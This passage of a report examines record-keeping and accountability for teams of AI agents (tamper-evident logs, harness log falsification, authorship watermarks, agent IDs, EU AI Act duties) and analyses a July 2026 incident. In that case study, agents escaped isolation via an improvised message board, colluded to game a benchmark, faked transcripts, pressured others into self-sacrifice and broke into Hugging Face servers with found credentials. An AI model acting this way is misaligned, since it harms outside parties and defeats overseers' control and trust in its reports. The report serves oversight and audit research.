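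Averaging the measures into one number would discard this information and give agents a new target. The operator should keep at least one measure out of training, selection and rewards. Park could see that the agents were pleasing the monitor instead of solving the problems only because the test results had never been part of their reward. If the operator later starts replacing agents that do badly on the reserved measure, that measure also becomes a selection score, and the operator will need to reserve another.

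## Records and identities that tie actions to agents

Every measure so far requires the operator to know which agent did what. An operator can't replay, credit or audit an agent without a record that separates its actions from those of other agents.

### What a record has to contain

The table shows what to record about each action, using C's fourth version of the program in the duplicate-customer run as the example.

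| Item | Example | Methods that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and role | C, as coder | All of them |
| Model version and settings | The exact release that C ran on | Replay; replacing an agent's model |
| Instructions and tools | C's role description and list of tools | Replay; the test for free riding |
| Inputs seen | P's plan and R's comments, but not the request | Replay; influence; blame |
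| Action, with its details | The full text of the program | Finding the decisive error; credit from a single run; collusion |
| Tool result | The output when C ran the program | Replay without repeating a real refund or deletion |
| Cost | 20,000 tokens | Imposed cost |
| Time | When C started and finished | Delay; whether an alarm came before a vote |

Replay needs nearly all of these, plus a saved copy of the files as they were before the action.

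A record can include every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the answer. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents followed the rule. For example, if agents may delete customer records only after a person approves, a log with no field for approvals can't show whether they complied, however many entries it has.

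Failed attempts are also worth recording. In another example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. A log with only the final email can't show whether the agent was correcting a mistake or getting around the check.

### Making a log hard to alter

A common protection is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

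h(t) = H( h(t − 1), t, entry(t) )

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, keeps a log in which each entry's fingerprint is computed from its contents and the previous fingerprint. If someone edits an entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute its fingerprint and every later one. To guard against this, the operator can regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly argues that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

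Nian, Yuan and colleagues rank the protection of records from weakest to strongest: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A digital signature lets an outsider check who produced an entry without relying on the operator's system. In one system they describe, checking each tool call and adding a signed entry took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

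### Who writes the log

These protections show that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but the entry may have been false from the start. The program that passes messages between a model and its tools, called a harness, usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. They then made one harness falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain verified in all 28. (Falsified records also featured in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.)

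Logs can be misleading even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, for this reason or a similar one.

Even careful readers often miss altered log entries. Three language models could name the fault in 74% to 91% of runs by reading the log. But when Dai and colleagues altered one entry in a log, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed the change only 49% of the time, and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered logs. Panels of three people noticed the change 37% of the time and wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered logs.

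A second log, written by a process that the harness couldn't control, worked much better. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. Software then compared the two logs. Anything that appeared only in the second log was an omission from the harness's log, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log was an addition or a rewrite.

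With GPT-5.5 and all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs, until the researchers added more exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write. An operator who adopts a new harness should therefore expect some false alarms at first.

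The second log has to cover tools as well as messages. In 11 runs, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the messages in both logs agreed. The second log had also recorded the test program's exit code, which showed the failure in all 11.

An operator could falsify the second log too, but the company that provides the model keeps its own copies of the messages. All 708 that Dai and colleagues retrieved matched. Someone who wasn't present can therefore check the messages without trusting the operator, although the provider doesn't see what the tools did.

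### A genuine log can be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain why the second writer is necessary. Suppose a firm says that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm in March, and the agent's log contains two emails, both approved. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and not logged it, so nobody can confirm the firm's claim from the log alone, even if the firm has securely signed the log.

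One unapproved email in the mail server's log is enough to refute the claim that an agent sent only approved emails, as long as the record of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim is harder because it requires a record of every email the agent sent, kept by a system that the agent can neither edit nor bypass.

In a team, that system must also tell the agents apart. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. A person may have used the same account, so nobody knows who sent the fourth. The operator will have the same problem if P, C and R share an account, so each agent needs its own login and no access to the others'.

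### Recovering authorship from the text

Sometimes only the text survives, for example when someone has pasted a team's report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to work out which agent wrote each part, if the operator prepared in advance.

Each agent has a secret key that makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that also depends on the previous token. An auditor who holds all the keys measures how well the text fits each agent's pattern, averaging over 64 tokens at a time. The agent with the best fit is the probable author of that stretch, and a change in the best-fitting agent marks a probable boundary between authors.

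This method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent in teams of four to six agents running Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5-mini, which had to divide up the text without keys, got 19% to 32% right. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so most of the benefit comes from having keys rather than from this particular method. The patterns had no detectable effect on accuracy in two sets of 100 maths problems.

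The method is much less useful for explaining failures. Nian, Cao and colleagues removed the agents' names from transcripts in the Who&When benchmark, used the method to restore them, and asked Llama-3.1-8B to identify the agent at fault. The model was right 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, compared with 33% to 54% with the original names and at most 4% without names or keys. But most of these transcripts came from the benchmark's generated runs, where a random guess from the list of agents is right about 29% of the time. A stronger model might make better use of the restored names.

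Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5 percentage points, even when the auditor knew where each agent's text began and ended. The method assumes honest agents, and nobody in the tests tried to remove or forge a pattern. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't change how it picks tokens, so the provider would have to add the keys. The pattern can identify the agent that wrote the words but can't show which agent had the idea.

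### Identifiers for agents

A model's name is not enough to identify an agent, because P, C and R may all run on the same model. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose giving an ID to each instance, such as a single chat session, so that anyone dealing with it could look up information such as its safety certifications. They think IDs are most justified where an AI system could have a large impact, for example by making payments or contacting people.

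*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the organisation that runs it. When an orchestrator creates sub-agents during a run, each sub-agent's ID should also link back to the orchestrator. Otherwise, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, an agent could divide a harmful task among sub-agents and nobody could connect the parts.

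IDs create risks of their own, because attackers could steal one or use it to target an agent's user. The operator also has to verify who owns each ID, since an owner can gain credit by registering one agent under several names.

According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale. The standards are still in draft. Zhao and colleagues describe a September 2026 draft in which a separate server issues an agent's permissions, and a click in the agent's own chat window doesn't count as authorisation by itself.

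### From an agent to someone who must answer

Once the surname error is traced to P, the operator knows what to fix. But P can't pay compensation or appear in court, so customers whose records have disappeared need the error traced further, to a person or an organisation they can hold responsible.

Records often don't trace an action back to whoever initiated it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task, so whoever instructed A can't be identified from it. The fast logging system they describe has the same weakness, because it records the agent that acted but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

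A sensible way to divide responsibility is by who controlled what. If P's model regularly turns "same email address" into "same surname", its developer should answer for that. The operator decided that neither C nor R would see the request, and should answer for letting the program run on real records without a backup. The user is responsible for the request, and would bear more of the blame if it had said "remove duplicates" without defining a duplicate. This is only a guide. Zhao and colleagues note that showing an agent broke a policy does not settle who is legally liable.

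The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company can therefore be the provider of a team of agents that it builds from rented models that another company trained and sells under its own name. If it builds the team for its own use, it can be both provider and deployer.

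### What the law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market or in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

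Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the same minimum for deployers in its summary of Article 26.

Many teams that write software or do research will fall outside these duties because their work isn't high-risk. Even for covered systems, Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must record at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For everything else, it doesn't list fields, require signatures or specify who should write the log. An operator could probably comply with a log that can't be used to tell P's actions from C's. Standards may fill some of this gap. Zhao and colleagues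 report that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026.

### Privacy, storage and false confidence

Replaying a run requires a record of everything each agent read, which may include customers' names, addresses and messages. The law may require the operator to erase this data, but deleting entries breaks a hash chain. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, has the same conflict between erasing data and keeping an unchangeable record.

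*aiAuthZ* partly solves this by encrypting the sensitive contents and building the chain from their fingerprints, so the operator can erase the contents later and the chain still verifies. After that, the log still shows what the system decided, but nobody can replay the run. Anyone can also compute the fingerprint of a guessed email address and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by mixing a random secret into each entry before computing its fingerprint, then deleting the secret along with the contents.

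The storage needed depends on how the operator saves the inputs. Suppose a run has 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens, and the agent rereads everything so far before each step. Saving the full input every time takes about 1.2 million tokens, while saving each piece once and pointing back to it takes 50,000. Dai and colleagues' second log needed only 1.08 times the space of the logs it checked, but took 2.78 times in practice because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. An operator without space for full records of every run could keep them for high-stakes actions and a random sample of other runs, but couldn't replay the rest.

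The most serious objection is that a detailed log can create false confidence, because it looks convincing even when it is incomplete. The three models in Dai and colleagues' study overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points. A record of human approval can also mislead, since it shows that someone clicked a button but not that they understood what they were approving. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing an audit method by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often the auditor reaches the wrong verdict, but they have not yet run such a test.

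## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board they had improvised inside a shared service, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had assembled these agents as a team or given them a common score, so the incident is a hard test for ideas such as free riding and cost shifting.

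### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and included seven questions, mainly about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's response.

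The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some editing decisions.

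They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the model's written reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set.

To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They could not trace the last one, so up to about 5% of all messages could plausibly have authors outside the set. Tracing also showed that each name on the board usually belonged to a single agent, which had been uncertain because the agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name.

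The investigators could usually establish who wrote a message, but not what would have happened without it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated, so the investigators could not rerun them. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, apparently in small tests.

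### From a request for help to an attack

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a particular software flaw. Some of the tasks may be impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

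On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help on the board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, and they soon worked out how to produce answers without solving the tasks. They believed a grader would check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days on joint projects to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about this grader.

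On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and posted them. Early the next morning it found a way to read data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Another agent ran commands on a server that afternoon. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

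OpenAI's grader never ran the check that the agents expected. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so they gained nothing from the attack.

### Seven hundred participants and no decisive error

Three agents seem especially important to the attack. One founded the board and later asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another found the credentials and the first way in. A third, which called itself JAN183411, was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

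Stopping any one of the three agents would probably not have prevented the attack. Agents had already started another message board about five hours before the main one. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in an unrelated experiment had found six other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. Many agents were looking for ways further into the servers when JAN183411 succeeded. If another agent would have replaced each of the three, none of them passes the but-for test. In that case, the attack has no decisive error, even though about 700 agents took part.

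Degree of responsibility doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose nine other agents would have found the credentials if the first had not. The finder's degree of responsibility is then 1/10 in a model that records only who was searching, but can be 1 in a model that also records who found them first. Nobody knows how many agents would really have found them, and finding out would require rerunning the agents against a copy of Hugging Face.

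Decisions by OpenAI that made a difference are easier to identify. During this test, OpenAI did not run its software that monitors models' reasoning. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, giving the model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Either precaution might have prevented the attack, no matter which agents were involved.

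OpenAI also had several warnings that it missed or did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders linked an alert to agents using a shared service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

These decisions are the best candidates for but-for causes, but Wijk and colleagues' agreement excluded them, so the evidence about them comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in how the incident is described. OpenAI's claim about monitoring also concerns the system it uses now, not the one it had in July.

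### Who coordinated

The main coordinator of the cheating projects had the same task as the board's founder but a larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE, followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted. The founder gave PHASEONE its notes, and PHASEONE then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often delegated the work further. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE.

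JAN183411 and an agent called LILY were among those that directed the attack. PHASEONE was not a main coordinator. It assigned some work on Hugging Face but appeared to lose interest when this turned up nothing useful for its aims.

Orders explain only some of the participation. The investigators had a model classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons, and the table shows some of the categories.

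| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not check these labels carefully. Written reasons can also be misleading. Batra and colleagues found that agents in debates had often settled on a new answer before reasoning about it. But the timing also supports the conclusion that news of a discovery probably recruited more agents than orders did. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% of agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent confirmed that the first way in worked.

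To estimate influence, the investigators had a model rate from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what its reader did. At the height of the attack, about 60% of all messages and files concerned Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the highest-rated messages. The model judged influence from the log, so it could give a message a high rating even if the reader would have done the same thing without it.

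Individual exchanges show how much authority one agent could have over another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Agents could also restrain each other. One proposed emailing a dataset's owner to request access, asked the others for consent, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it.

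The sharp fall in activity at the end of the attack doesn't show how much the coordinators mattered. All 11 agents that a model had identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by early on 12 July, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little of use to the agents.

The agents colluded, in the sense that they coordinated towards an aim that conflicted with OpenAI's. An operator who looked for collusion only in unusually high scores would have missed it, because the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

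### Did anyone free ride?

Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free riding, by which they meant an agent working only on its own task while encouraging others to do work that would help everyone. A small fraction of agents stayed focused on their own tasks, but most shared discoveries freely.

This is weak evidence that nobody free rode. The investigators searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including agents helping others without benefiting themselves, but they didn't search for agents that took help and gave nothing back. An agent that used discoveries from the board and never posted could easily have escaped notice. The investigators matched many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so someone with access to the data could look for such agents.

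A list of them would still need careful reading, because some may have had too little budget left to help, and others may have repeated work already under way, a problem that PHASEONE noticed. Leave-one-out scores would not help, because with about 700 participants nearly every agent's score would be close to zero.

Some agents also refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face, called it unethical and declined to join. An agent that read the messages on the board, returned to its own task and shared nothing might look like a free rider to the agents posting there, but OpenAI would consider it one of the better-behaved agents. Whether an agent is withholding effort it owes depends on whose aim counts as the team's, and OpenAI had never authorised this group's aim.

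### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's projects needed agents to risk failing their own tasks. An experiment might crash an agent's run or require the agent to end it by submitting its work early. PHASEONE often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer.

In one case, an agent urged another agent that had little budget left to try something that might permanently crash it. The second agent agreed and announced the experiment. Its transcript ends right after the announcement, and it never reported back.

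Another agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. The agent received a message saying that it had nothing to lose, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. It appears to have given in, but the investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment. They also pieced the message together from two fragments and are not certain they did so correctly.

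Some volunteers were nearly out of budget, but one had a very large budget left and worried that ending its run would forfeit its own chance of success. Others told it to end its run anyway, and it agreed. The investigators could not determine what happened next.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that agents crashed themselves. On 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop an experiment because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, and no more than four had stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators did not have time to confirm that the experiment caused them to stop.

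One agent encouraged others to take a risk that it later declined to take itself. It proposed an experiment that could reveal how the grader worked, and several agents near the end of their budgets tried it. When its own run was about to end, it decided that the risk to its task outweighed the value of more information and cancelled its experiment minutes before submitting.

### Can copies of one model exploit one another?

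Nearly all these agents were copies of one model. If they shared a single aim, a loss to one copy would matter only through its effect on that aim, so it would make sense for the agent with the least to lose to bear it. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of completing its task, and an experiment that ends its run would raise the chance of success for each of 300 others by one percentage point. The group would give up 0.02 expected successes and gain 3.

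The copies might also agree in advance that agents with small budgets should volunteer, because an agent that did not yet know how large its budget would be would improve its overall chances by accepting that rule. Some of the volunteers reasoned about the group's benefit. One called its contribution altruistic, and another called its sacrifice rational because its own prospects were already close to zero.

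Agents running on the same model can still have different interests. OpenAI gave each agent its own task, budget and score. A recruiter could continue its run and use what the volunteer had discovered, while the volunteer lost its run and could no longer benefit. Whether an agent has shifted a loss onto another depends on which agent bears the loss and whose record shows it. The volunteer's failed run would not appear in the recruiter's record, even if both agents had identical weights.

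The agents' behaviour also suggests that they only partly shared the same aims. One tried to delay its sacrifice, and another cancelled the kind of experiment it had proposed to others. Agents usually helped each other freely, but a few bargained for equal favours, and some ignored requests to stop interfering with others' work. Copies of a model can free ride on one another in simpler settings, as the copies of o1-mini did in the public goods game.

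The recruiters were also wrong about what they were asking volunteers to give up. They argued that agents that had already seen a cheated answer had no chance of passing. Since the grader never checked for this, such an agent could have passed by submitting the answer. Both sides made the same mistake, so this was not deception, but the volunteer may have lost a passing score while helping to investigate a check that didn't exist. (OpenAI lost nothing of value, because a pass obtained by cheating would have made its test less accurate.)

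On balance, some agents did shift burdens onto others, but it is less clear whether this was exploitation. Exploitation in the moral sense would require an individual run to have interests of its own, and an agent's written concern for its task does not establish that it does. OpenAI also had not authorized the recruiters to assign work, so even a sacrifice that helped the whole group was not legitimately delegated.

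The recruiters were not free riding, because they put a lot of effort into the group's projects. The agent that cancelled its own experiment came closer to free riding, because it had encouraged others to take a risk that it then avoided. But it had also concluded that the group already had enough evidence, so it may not have withheld anything useful.

The distinction between copies matters to an operator regardless of how the moral question is settled. Suppose OpenAI had trained the model on the results of these runs, scoring each one separately. If recruiters passed more often than volunteers, training would have made the model more likely to press others to take risks and less likely to volunteer, even though the same model did both.

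### Who paid outside the group

Hugging Face had no part in the test but bore a large share of the harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt compromised servers, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

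To investigate the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but commercial models blocked its requests because the material included real attack commands. The company ran an open model on its own computers instead.

The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. On another service, they stored files in a user's account after finding that user's credentials exposed online. OpenAI paused training on its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

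Neither the imposed-cost formula nor token counts would include the outsiders' losses. Token counts would show only that agents with large budgets worked for a long time on difficult tasks, as OpenAI had set them up to do.

Hugging Face could not hold anyone responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, because it did not know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI found evidence of a connection on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability. Identifying which of the 700 agents ran each command helps explain how the attack developed, but Hugging Face first needed to know which company was running them.
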